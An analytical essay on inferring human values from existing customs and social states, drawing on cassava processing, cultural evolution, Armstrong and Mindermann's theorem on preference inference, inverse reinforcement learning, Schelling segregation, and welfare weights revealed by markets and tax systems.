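The best-known example, from evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, concerns manioc, or cassava, a starchy root that many people in the tropics live on. University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces much of the relevant chapter. Bitter manioc grows well in poor soil and resists insects, partly because it contains compounds that release hydrogen cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon grow mostly bitter manioc, although safer kinds are available. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why “Bitter” Cassava?*, suspected that more reliable yields were part of the reason.

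Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash cassava roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the fibre and starch to stand for two more days before baking them. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, explain that the plant stores linamarin inside its cells and keeps an enzyme that breaks it down in the cell walls. Grating tears the cells open and mixes the two, producing hydrogen cyanide, which can then escape before anyone eats the food. Darna Dufour and colleagues measured the cyanide at each stage and found that it fell every time, until almost none was left.

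Henrich argues that a cook could hardly discover this alone. She has rarely or never seen anyone with cyanide poisoning, because the process works. If she only boiled the roots, they would lose their bitterness and nobody would get sick that day. Over years, the remaining cyanide would cause goitre, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs, but few people would blame a food they had always eaten. Henrich calls such steps causally opaque, meaning that the people who carry them out cannot easily tell what the steps do.

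Bayes' rule shows why an experiment would mislead her. Suppose she skips the two-day wait for a month and her family stays well. If the wait is pointless, the chance of that result is close to 100%. If the wait is essential, the chance might still be 99%, because the harm takes so long to appear. The result is only about 1.01 times as likely if the wait is pointless as if it is essential, so she has learned almost nothing. But it will look like a success to her, and she has good reason to want one, since Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on manioc.

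When people in Africa have cut the process short, some have developed konzo, a sudden and permanent paralysis of the legs that follows weeks of eating badly processed bitter cassava with too little protein. In Mozambique in 1981, more than 1,000 people developed it during a drought, and doctors at first suspected a virus. Nzwalo and Cliff count 6,788 reported cases up to 2009, while an unofficial estimate put the number in the Democratic Republic of Congo at 100,000 in 2000. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* describes how women in the Congolese district of Kahemba are supposed to soak the roots for three or four nights, but many take shortcuts when food is scarce or traders are buying heavily. Konzo has reportedly affected up to 20% of people in some of the district's villages.

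These outbreaks are strong evidence that processing matters, but they don't confirm Henrich's account of why people keep doing it. The villagers cut the processing short because they were hungry or needed money, not because they had reasoned their way out of a tradition they didn't understand. Hans Rosling, a doctor who investigated the 1981 outbreak, recalled that everyone there had always known that cassava needed three days' processing.

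Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans are acting on faith either. The laborious early steps have the obvious benefits of removing the bitterness and preventing immediate sickness. Only the final wait seems to require blind trust, and it takes little effort. Dufour told Mercier and Morin that the wait lets the mixture ferment, which gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that the Tukanoans prefer. Mercier and Morin accept that people may have acquired this taste from a custom they already followed, and suggest testing this by giving people from other cultures bread made with and without the wait. A forum post, *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, goes further and attributes the whole process to careful observation and reasoning.

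Mercier and Morin's explanation weakens the case for blind imitation but makes the AI's problem harder. A cook who says she waits because the bread tastes better is telling the truth, but she doesn't mention that waiting also removes cyanide. An AI that took her answer as the full explanation might suggest a flavouring that gives the same sourness in an hour but leaves the cyanide in the bread.

People can also give a false reason for a custom that works. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Henrich suggests that the cracks were useful because they were random. Caribou can learn to avoid hunters who return to the sites of past successes, and people are bad at choosing at random without help. This explanation is plausible but undemonstrated. If it is correct, a hunter who learned that the bones could not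 foretell anything would probably stop using them and catch fewer caribou.

### From survival to worth

The general argument has four steps:

1. Customs vary between groups and over time.
2. People copy those who do well, and groups with better customs grow.
3. Harmful customs therefore tend to die out.
4. So a custom that has lasted is probably doing some good.

Differences in a custom between societies are some of the best evidence that it has a function. The biologists Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman collected 4,578 traditional recipes from around the world and found that people in hotter climates used more spices, especially those that kill bacteria best. An accident of taste would not explain why people use more spice where meat spoils faster. But a custom that every society shares has never competed with an alternative, so its survival is much weaker evidence that it has a function.

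People copy less selectively than the argument requires. In experiments, people who watch someone open a puzzle box copy the pointless steps along with the useful ones, even when they are alone and even when the experimenter has told them not to. Similarly, someone who copies a successful hunter may copy his lucky hat as well as his tracking methods. Such copying helps preserve useful steps that people can't explain, such as the two-day wait, but it preserves useless ones just as well.

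How much a custom's age proves depends on how much faster the bad ones die out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a useful custom has a 99% chance of lasting through each generation, a useless but harmless one 98%, and a harmful one 90%. Over forty generations, or about a thousand years:

P(lasts, if useful) = 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

P(lasts, if useless but harmless) = 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

P(lasts, if harmful) = 0.90⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015

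A useful custom is about 45 times as likely as a harmful one to survive that long, but only 1.5 times as likely as a useless one. Over ten generations, it is only 2.6 times as likely to survive as a harmful one. So great age is good evidence that a custom is not killing the people who follow it, but weak evidence that it helps them.

Even that depends on harm making a custom less likely to last. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* reports that children in areas with konzo show cognitive impairment even if they don't have the disease. Neighbours choosing whom to copy are unlikely to notice this impairment, so a way of preparing cassava that causes it could last as long as a safe one. A custom's survival is therefore not evidence that it avoids harms nobody notices.

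Selection may also favour a custom for reasons that have little to do with the welfare of the people who follow it. *Hayek and the Forces of History* treats population size as the criterion of evolutionary success in Hayek's theory. By that measure, a rule that makes girls marry at fourteen might succeed by raising the birth rate, regardless of its effect on the girls. *The Evolution of the Market* accepts much of Hayek's account but concludes that successful replication isn't an adequate reason to leave something alone. Some critics accused Hayek of implying that every existing society is good, including Nazi Germany. In *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, Whitman replies that Hayek never thought cultural evolution had to produce the best result, but he agrees with the critics that it often doesn't.

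Conditions can change faster than customs do. Drought raises the amount of cyanide in cassava, sometimes so much that the full traditional process no longer makes it safe. Scientists have since developed an extra step, wetting the flour, that removes much of the remaining cyanide. According to *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages*, 30–40% of households adopted it in two Mozambican villages and fewer in a third, compared with 68–94% in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Mozambican villages were having normal rain and few or no new cases of konzo, so people there had little incentive to adopt it. In the Congolese district, new cases appeared every year. People evidently can revise a custom when they see the harm, but a revision that depends on visible harm comes only after some people have been hurt.

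The anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued in *Sick Societies* (1992) that many traditional societies kept up practices that damaged their members' health or happiness, and that other anthropologists had been too ready to assume that any lasting practice must serve a purpose. A harmful norm can last because anyone who abandons it alone would be worse off, and people may enforce an arbitrary rule as strictly as a useful one. Edgerton's cases rule out treating a custom's survival as proof of its worth, but survival can still be evidence, since evidence can point the wrong way in particular cases.

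### Keeping things for their own sake

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism that needs none of these premises. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) argues for a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. Suppose a robot could replace a family's scarred kitchen table, where three children learned to read, with a better one. The family might still have reason to refuse, because they may value the table as the particular thing it is or for its place in their lives. Cohen adds, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve everything. The bias is not absolute, so a good enough replacement could still be justified (*Finding Oneself in the Other*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

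Philosophers disagree about whether this intuition needs a special principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that someone who wants only the best overall outcome can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's history as part of its value. The new table would then be worth less than it seemed, because nobody learned to read at it. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three ways to justify the intuition and defends the one that focuses on how our actions affect the valuable object itself.

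Cohen thinks the current state of the world matters because of what is in it, whether or not it is evidence of anything. His view could justify protecting an ancient forest that nobody planted, which RLSP would overlook because no human effort went into it. But his view covers only things that have value, so it would not cover the birthday envelope if the custom has no value to anyone. It also gives an AI no method for finding out which things have value.

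### Caution about removal

The argument from survival does support caution before removing an old custom, particularly one whose benefits might take years to show. Removing it may destroy knowledge that nobody can reconstruct, while people who keep it for another year can still drop it later. But keeping a custom can take a lot of time, a quarter of every day for Tukanoan women, so the caution should last only until someone finds out what the custom does. An AI may be much better placed to find out than Henrich's cook, because it can look up the chemistry or ask a laboratory to measure the cyanide in bread made with and without the wait.

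Promoting a custom needs a stronger argument, because its survival is evidence only that it works in the conditions where it survived. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* describes konzo outbreaks in three countries. In each case, people of the same ethnic group living only 5 km away had almost no konzo, probably because they ate more fish or game. A way of preparing cassava that was safe for people by a lake could paralyse their neighbours inland. If AI systems encouraged everyone to adopt the same long-lived customs, there would also be less variation from which to learn which ones work. An AI should warn a Tukanoan cook not to skip the two-day wait until somebody has tested the bread, but it has no reason to recommend the wait to a family that eats sweet manioc.

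## The case that observation alone cannot reveal values

RLSP could infer from an unbroken vase that Alice cared about it only because its designers had specified how competently she pursues what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that without this information, an observer could learn nothing about what a person wants, even if it knew what the person would do in every possible situation.

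### Any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. The reward function R scores what the person wants. The planner p turns those scores into actions, and it contains all the person's skill, habits, biases and blunders. Together they produce the policy π, a complete list of what the person would do in each situation:

π = p(R)

The observer sees only π and has to recover both p and R. This is like learning that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name them. They might be 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4.

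The theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p produces π when given R. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π, so p(R) = π for every R. Alice's careful route round the vase is therefore compatible with her loving vases, hating them, or wanting something unrelated to them.

Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any behaviour without explaining it:

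| Pair | What Alice wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing: every action scores 0 | She follows her policy whatever the scores |
| (p_g, R_π) | To do what she does: that scores 1 and anything else 0 | She takes the action with the highest score |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Not to do what she does: that scores −1 and anything else 0 | She takes the action with the lowest score |

The same problem arises with more realistic planners. An appendix to the paper describes a poker game in which Alice has a full house and must call or fold. Bob has been playing very confidently, but only one unlikely pair of cards would let him beat her. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and worked out that she would probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and took his confidence as a sign that he would. These motives are opposites in this hand, and a sensible person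 could have either. An observer could wait for a hand in which Alice knows Bob's cards, but would learn about her motive only by assuming that she plays that hand sensibly.

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and from then on presses another. The outsider may have overridden what the agent wanted, as forced brain surgery would. But the switch may instead have freed the agent from a social obligation, or changed what it enjoys. Similarly, if a man stops going to church when he moves to the city, we can't tell from his attendance record which of these explains the change.

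An AI also cannot protect itself by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. Whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits all the evidence.

### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By that measure, the degenerate pairs do very well:

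1. Any pair that fits Alice's behaviour also generates it, since a program only has to apply p to R.
2. Once a program has her behaviour, a few more lines turn it into any of the degenerate pairs. For the second pair, the extra lines need only say "score 1 for whatever Alice does".
3. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits.

This leaves open whether the true pair is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't, because an accurate description of human error is enormously complicated. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair would have to specify how strong this bias is in Alice. But any program that reproduces her behaviour has to get her chocolate purchases right too, so this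 detail doesn't count against the true pair in particular.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a description of Alice's mistakes contains information that her behaviour doesn't, since people disagree about which actions are mistakes. This is the weakest part of their case. Good theories in general contain information that no record of actual events does. The laws of physics, for example, imply what would have happened in experiments that nobody ran.

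The point about opposites is harder to answer. If (p, R) fits Alice's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), in which she wants the reverse and does everything wrong. The second description adds only two minus signs. The usual way of favouring short programs halves a theory's probability for every extra bit, so a description ten bits longer would be about a thousand times less likely. But which description is longer depends on the programming language. Engineers often give a machine penalties to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. In a language built around penalties, the shortest program for Alice might store a list of scores and always choose the lowest. An AI that read that list as her reward function would work for everything she was trying to avoid.

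### Hume's gap

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from what is without a further premise. Armstrong and Mindermann regard their theorem as an instance of this gap. Alice's policy describes what she does. Her reward function corresponds to what ought to be, because it is the standard that makes some of her actions successes and others mistakes, and her behaviour doesn't contain that standard.

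The missing premise appears in the mathematics too. To use Bayes' rule, the observer needs the probability of Alice's behaviour given each reward function:

P(π given R) = Σ P(π given R, p) × P(p), over all planners p

The sum cannot be calculated until somebody decides how likely each planner is. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a starting belief a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what people want or how rational they are that cannot come from observation alone.

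The parallel with Hume is inexact because what Alice wants is arguably a fact about her, and evidence other than her behaviour might bear on it. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an observer could tell from the steps of her reasoning whether she was working out the odds or reading Bob's manner, but the observer would still have to know what each step in her brain represented. Even someone who discovered what she wanted would still have to show that an AI ought to help her get it, which is Hume's original gap between is and ought.

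### What a single state leaves out

The theorem assumes an observer who knows Alice's whole policy and exactly how the world works. A robot that finds an unbroken vase knows far less. It can't tell which routes Alice took, and even a film of all five trips in the earlier example would not show what she would do if someone moved the vase. She may take the long way round to protect the vase, or because a floorboard squeaks on the short way. The robot could distinguish these explanations if it knew her full policy, but it can't do so from the intact vase alone.

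Observing a state also can't distinguish between two pairs that produce the same behaviour. They make every state equally likely, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is exactly 1. Suppose the robot considers an Alice who wants the vase smashed but blunders so often that she spares it on 99% of her trips. After five trips, the chance of an intact vase is 0.951, the same as for a careful Alice. If the robot starts with equal odds on the careful, indifferent and blundering versions, it ends up 47% confident that she is careful, compared with 88% when it considered only the first two. More trips could never raise that figure above 50%. The robot is right to dismiss the blundering Alice, but its reason has to come from an assumption about people, because the room contains no evidence that favours the careful Alice over her.

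### When everyone drives on the left

With many people, the difficulty no longer depends on strange planners. Suppose everyone in a country drives on the left and an AI wants to know which side a particular driver prefers. Using invented numbers, the driver gets 10 points for keeping to the same side as everyone else, plus 1 point for being on the side they like. When all the others keep left, the scores are:

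| Driver | Keeps left | Keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers left | 11 | 0 |
| Prefers right | 10 | 1 |
| Indifferent | 10 | 0 |

All three do best to keep left, so a rational driver keeps left with probability 1 in each case. If the AI started with odds of 25 to 25 to 50 for the three possibilities, then after seeing the driver on the left it has:

25 × 1 : 25 × 1 : 50 × 1 = 25 : 25 : 50

An AI that watches traffic learns nothing about which side of the road a driver prefers, and watching for another year wouldn't help. If the early drivers chose freely, the side they settled on might be weak evidence of what they liked, but not of what drivers like today.

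RLSP's noisy model of choice changes the result very little. A driver who prefers the left loses 11 points by straying to the right, while one who prefers the right loses only 9, so the driver who prefers the left is slightly less likely to stray. Each correct trip is therefore about 1.0001 times as likely from a driver who prefers the left. It would take roughly 6,500 faultless trips by the same driver to double the odds that they prefer the left, and even that assumes people stray because of their preferences and not because they are tired.

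Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse coordination games in general. For each driver, seeing the country keep left establishes only one inequality:

R(I keep left, others keep left) ≥ R(I keep right, others keep left)

Seeing everyone drive on the left places no limit on what a driver would get if everybody kept right, which might be wonderful or disastrous. Freihaut and Ramponi use the stag hunt as their example. If an observer sees both hunters hunting stag, one reward table that fits the evidence gives each of them −10 when both hunt hare, although in the real game that would be a stable second-best outcome.

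This is why an AI can't recognise an inefficient equilibrium by watching it. The inequality compares following the pattern with being the only one to abandon it, but whether the equilibrium is inefficient depends on what would happen if everyone changed together. The employees who fill the birthday envelope have had no chance to show whether they would all be happier without the custom.

Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, note that rewards of zero for every outcome fit any equilibrium, since people who care about nothing never gain by changing what they do. They propose finding every set of rewards that fits, rather than guessing one. Even that can be impossible if the observer sees only samples of behaviour. If a driver never keeps right, keeping right may be much worse for them. But if they deliberately keep right once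 in a million trips, the two sides must be equally good for them, because a rational person doesn't mix a better option with a worse one. An observer would need to see an enormous number of trips to tell these cases apart. Barbara and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming either that people use an option reasonably often if they use it at all, or that they are only approximately in equilibrium.

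A better remedy is to see how people respond when others behave differently. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study games in which a leader commits to a course of action and a follower responds, as poachers respond to park rangers' patrols. They prove that in some games, if the leader always behaves the same way, even unlimited observation doesn't reveal enough about the follower's rewards for the leader to choose well. Their algorithm varies the leader's behaviour to draw out informative responses. Halving the loss from acting on what the algorithm has learned takes about four times as many observations, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate in the hardest cases.

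The driving example shows how much variation can help. Suppose a driver in a simulator meets traffic that is evenly split between left and right. Neither side is safer, so only the 1 point for taste distinguishes them. Under the same noisy model, a driver who prefers left chooses left 73% of the time, and one who prefers right does so 27% of the time. A single choice therefore shifts the odds between the two preferences by a factor of 2.7, as much as about 9,400 ordinary trips. But this calculation, like the algorithm of Bergerault and colleagues, assumes how noisily people pursue their rewards. Varying the traffic removes the ambiguity from other people's behaviour, but not the one that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

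### Mild wishes and a divided town

An observer can't tell from traffic which side of the road drivers prefer, and some social patterns can mislead an observer about what people want. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling showed that people with fairly mild preferences about their neighbours can end up in sharply divided districts.

A hypothetical town has two districts, West and East, each with 100 homes occupied by 50 Reds and 50 Blues. People are happy to live in a mixed district but will move if their own group's share of it falls too low. One Blue in West wants the district to be at least 50% Blue, another wants at least 49%, and so on down to 1%. The Reds in East have the same range of minimums for their own group, and nobody in either district wants more than 50%. The average minimum is 25.5%, and everyone is content.

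Then the most easy-going Blue in West and the most easy-going Red in East swap homes to be nearer work. West is now 49% Blue, so the Blue who wanted 50% Blue swaps with the Red in East who wanted 50% Red. That leaves West 48% Blue, so the Blue who wanted 49% swaps next. Each swap satisfies the two people who move but makes two more people want to move. After 50 swaps, West is entirely Red and East is entirely Blue.

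An observer who assumed the map showed what people wanted would conclude that they wanted only neighbors of their own kind, about four times the share they asked for on average. Many of them may have preferred the mixed town, but a Blue who moved back alone would be the only Blue in West. The map would look the same if everyone had insisted on complete separation, so it is poor evidence for either explanation. If the town had still been mixed, the observer could at least have ruled out a general demand for separation.

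How easily a town divides depends on how people's wishes vary. If everyone wanted exactly 40%, the first ten chance swaps would upset nobody, and only the eleventh would set off the rest. In real cities, laws, lenders and landlords have also played a large part in dividing neighborhoods.

A record of who moved and when would be much more informative than the map. A Blue who stayed while West was 32% Blue and left when it reached 31% wanted it to be at least 32% Blue. The final map doesn't show this. But the record would be useful only if people moved because of their neighbours.

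### Assumptions that people share

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people must share normative assumptions, since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. For example, almost anyone would say that the shoppers who paid more because of their social security numbers made a mistake, even though their behaviour fits equally well with a taste for prices that resemble one's own number.

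In the comments on Armstrong's post, a reader argues that a few obvious assumptions might be enough. The reader picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seems to rule out the idea that he wants the opposite of what he does. This assumes that he is better than chance at getting what he wants, but that is easy to grant. Armstrong replies that any one absurd reward function is easy to rule out, but that a vast number of others remain, and that ruling them all out amounts to writing the right one by hand. Neither side settles how many assumptions it would take.

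Researchers have tested some candidate assumptions. In an interview with the researcher Daniel Filan, Shah described a 2019 project that tried to learn simulated people's biases and rewards together. With no further assumptions, the program reproduced the behaviour, but a robot that pursued the rewards it had learned scored about zero on average, no better than with random rewards. The project got better results by assuming that people plan in the same way for similar tasks and adding one of two other assumptions. One was that people are close to rational. The other was that the program already knows what they want in about half of the tasks, so it can learn their biases there and allow for them in the rest.

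Shah admits to having no formal definition of "the same planner", because a single planner could always contain a separate rule for each task. In practice, the project relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple patterns. So a preference for simplicity helps, but only alongside other assumptions.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict rewards from behaviour without a model of the planner. The network learns from examples of behaviour labelled with the rewards behind them, and it can work even when the behaviour is very bad at achieving its goal. New behaviour has to be of the same kind as the examples, and somebody has to know the true rewards to label them. These requirements are reasonable for a robot arm that is supposed to pick up a block, but much harder to meet for a family that works seven days a week, because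 labellers may disagree about whether the family is ambitious or trapped.

Assuming that we know what people want is safest when hardly anyone would dispute the assumption. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe research that assumes professional tennis players want to win and uses the direction of their serves to infer what they believe about their chances. They also report that Google Maps inferred route preferences from 110 million trips, and that its recommendations improved by 16–24% on a measure of route quality. Assuming that drivers are nearly rational does little harm here, because most of them are competently trying to get somewhere.

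Modelling people as noisily rational does more harm when they make the same mistake repeatedly. Shah gives the example of someone who prefers two chocolates in 31 days to one in 30 days, but takes the single chocolate when the thirtieth day comes. The model can treat an occasional lapse as random error, but if the lapse happens every time, an AI using the model will tend to infer that the person wanted the single chocolate. Schwarzer and colleagues cite proofs that a wrong model of behaviour almost always yields a wrong reward function, and that in some settings a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the inferred rewards. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects the assumption that people even roughly maximise expected utility.

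Another possible assumption is that people's expressions of regret are accurate. *Normative assumptions* extends this to what people say about their wants in general. This assumption would help with the chocolates if the person later said they wished they had waited. But people sometimes lie or tell less than the whole truth, as the post notes, and an employee who fears disapproval may well praise the birthday custom.

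People also share these assumptions less widely than everyday agreement suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and a study in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An AI can safely assume that its owner doesn't want to walk into walls, but people disagree about whether fasting, arranged marriage or lifelong thrift shows what someone wants or what they have failed to escape. An AI would most need the answer for practices like these.

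### What more varied observation adds

Economists and computer scientists have also studied how much ambiguity remains once the planner is known. Rawat and Rust give a trivial rule that always fits the observed behavior, which is to set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. If a man walks to the bakery by a footpath on 80% of mornings and by the road on 20%, the footpath gets a reward of −0.22 and the road −1.61, and a noisily rational walker with those rewards would behave exactly as he does. But these rewards imply that he likes the footpath itself, when he may only want bread and find the footpath quicker.

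The two explanations differ by a shaping term, which moves reward between a goal and the steps towards it without changing the best way to behave. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that, if a person's surroundings stay the same, no amount of observed behaviour can identify their rewards more precisely than this. Economists often get further by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every situation. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can fit all the past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when something changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) narrows the possibilities by adding facts about how much better some people perform than others, but the observer also needs a source for those facts.

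Watching how someone responds to a change in their surroundings can reveal values that more data from the same surroundings cannot. Suppose a man takes a footpath to get bread, and a new bridge makes the road quicker. If he only wants bread, he will switch to the road, but if he loves the footpath, he will stay on it. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant that doesn't affect their choices. The present state of the world supplies only one environment, but historical records of how people responded to new roads, laws or prices may supply others.

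The proof still requires the observer to know how the man plans. If he keeps taking the footpath after the bridge opens, he may love the path, or he may want to get his bread sooner but have never thought of changing his route. Pointing out the bridge to him would test this better than watching him for another year.

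## The case that the status quo records power and lowered expectations

Suppose a seaside town has harbour berths for 200 yachts, and its last bus leaves at six. The yacht owners paid for the berths, while the hotel cleaners who walk home at ten had no money to pay for a later bus. An AI studying the town might conclude that its residents care more about sailing than about buses, but the town reflects some people's wants much more than others'.

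Critics of the status quo think most of the world is like this town. They add that people who go without something for long enough may stop wanting it, so even asking the cleaners might not reveal the need for a bus.

### Ten times the money, ten times the weight

Economists have an exact version of the complaint about the harbour. In a competitive market, all consumers buy the best things they can afford, firms maximise their profits, and prices settle where supply meets demand. Takashi Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that the result is also what a planner would choose in order to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utility, a score for how satisfied each person is:

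W = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + …

Each α is the weight on one person's utility. It is inversely proportional to that person's marginal utility of income, which is the extra satisfaction they would get from one more euro. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Shoppers spend their money so that the last euro brings them the same satisfaction whatever they buy with it. Call that amount m.
2. A planner who maximises W keeps moving goods between people until the last euro's worth adds the same amount to W wherever it goes. So α × m must be the same for everyone.
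3. α is therefore proportional to 1/m.

An extra euro usually matters less to people who already have plenty, so the rich have a low m and a high weight. Suppose Ann spends €100,000 a year, Ben spends €10,000, and each one's utility is the natural logarithm of their spending. An extra euro adds 1/100,000 to Ann's utility and 1/10,000 to Ben's, so Ann gets ten times Ben's weight. A planner dividing €110,000 between them with those weights would give Ann €100,000 and Ben €10,000, just as the market did, whereas equal weights would give each of them €55,000.

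An AI that assumed the market had maximised social welfare would have to conclude that society cares ten times as much about Ann's satisfaction as about Ben's. But nobody chose these weights, which depend on what people own to begin with and what they can sell. If Ben inherited a fortune, his weight would rise even if society cared no more about him than before.

The factor of ten assumes that Ann and Ben get the same satisfaction from the same spending. Negishi's theorem doesn't require this, and without it the weights mean little, since measuring Ann's utility on a scale with ten times as many points would cut her weight to a tenth. Ann may also spend more because she chose to work longer hours, in which case part of the gap reflects her wants and not her power. Both objections are fair, but neither makes spending a better guide to what society values, because an AI would still need to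 know how satisfied Ann was and where her money came from.

Economists also use these weights to give advice. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes their role in models that calculate how much the world should spend on cutting carbon emissions. Maximising the total welfare of several regions would mean moving income from rich regions to poor ones, because a dollar does more good there. To prevent this, modellers run the model once without trade or transfers, work out the weights that make a dollar count equally everywhere, and run it again with those weights. Stanton objects that this freezes the present distribution of income and that most people who use the results don't know about it. In the same models, a dollar counts for less when it goes to future generations, because they will be richer, but not when it goes to regions that are rich today.

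Some modellers acknowledge that large transfers would improve welfare, but say that without the weights, underdevelopment would overshadow climate change. It is reasonable to want climate advice that doesn't depend on an unlikely redistribution of the world's income. But Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on Stanton's article, argues that good policy would count everyone's utility equally even where redistribution is impossible.

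For example, suppose nobody can move money between Ann and Ben, but their town can build one sea wall, which would save either Ann €1,000 a year or Ben €900. The wall would add about 0.01 to Ann's utility or 0.09 to Ben's, so a town that weighted their utility equally would protect Ben. With Negishi weights, Ann's gain counts as 0.10 and Ben's as 0.09, so the town would protect Ann.

### Reading a government's values off its taxes

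A tax system might be better evidence of what a society values than a market outcome, because parliaments vote on taxes and nobody designs the outcome of a market. Economists have tested this idea with the inverse-optimum method. The usual theory of taxation starts with weights for how much an extra euro matters at each level of income, then calculates the best taxes. The inverse method takes the actual taxes and calculates which weights would make them the best. This is much like IRL with a government in place of Alice.

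Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, explain the method with a thought experiment. Suppose a government takes one more euro from everyone who earns over €60,000. It gains a euro from each of them, but people who earn about €60,000 now have less reason to earn more, so they work a little less and pay less tax. The government shares what is left among the whole population. If the existing taxes were already the best possible by the government's own standards, the harm to people above €60,000 would exactly cancel the benefit of the shared money. When high incomes follow a common statistical pattern called a Pareto distribution, that condition gives:

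S = 1 − [t ÷ (1 − t)] × [ε ÷ (1 + ε)] × a

S is the average weight on people above a given income, where the average for the whole population is 1. The marginal tax rate, t, is the share of the next euro they earn that the government takes. The elasticity, ε, measures how much more people work when their hourly take-home pay rises. If it is 0.5, a 1% rise makes them work about 0.5% more. The number a is larger when there are fewer very high earners.

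The highest marginal rate in Bourguignon and Spadaro's French data was 57%, and the national statistics office estimated a at about 3. With an elasticity of 0.1, S is about 0.64, so an extra euro for the highest earners counts for roughly two thirds as much as an extra euro for the average person. With an elasticity of 0.5, S is about −0.33, which means the government would see some benefit in the highest earners losing money even if no one else received it. The tax law is the same in both cases, and the weights differ only because the government is assumed to hold different beliefs about how people respond to taxes.

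For the full study, Bourguignon and Spadaro used a 1995 survey of French households. The weights were positive and fell steadily with income when the calculation left out health insurance contributions. When it included them and the elasticity was 0.5, the average weight turned negative for single workers above roughly the 92nd percentile of wages. They conclude that the French authorities either believed people responded little to taxes, put a negative value on income for the rich, or were not maximising anything. They think the last two explanations are most likely, and suggest that real tax systems may result more from political forces than from any social objective. The same taxes fit several combinations of aims and beliefs, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem occurs in real data.

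Dutch elections provide better evidence of what politicians believe. The major parties send detailed tax plans to the CPB, a non-partisan economics bureau, which publishes estimates of the plans' effects. *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) applied the inverse method to four parties' plans for the 2002 election. It used the bureau's estimates of how people respond to taxes, which the parties also had and seldom disputed.

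As expected, all four parties gave the poor more weight than the rich, and the left-wing parties favoured the poor more than the right-wing parties did. So the method does pick up something about the parties' aims. But all four gave the most weight to people on middle incomes, and their weights for the rich were close to zero or slightly negative. The parties also differed little from the existing tax system, despite their heated campaigns. On a measure based on the variance of the weights, the Labour party and the conservative-liberals departed from it by 2% to 3%, the Christian Democrats by 5% and the Socialists by 14%.

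With this method, a rule can easily be mistaken for a value. The Socialists planned to withdraw a child subsidy completely once a family's income reached €90,000. The calculation therefore suggests that they cared much more about families just below that income than about families just above it. A more natural explanation is that they needed a cutoff and chose a round number.

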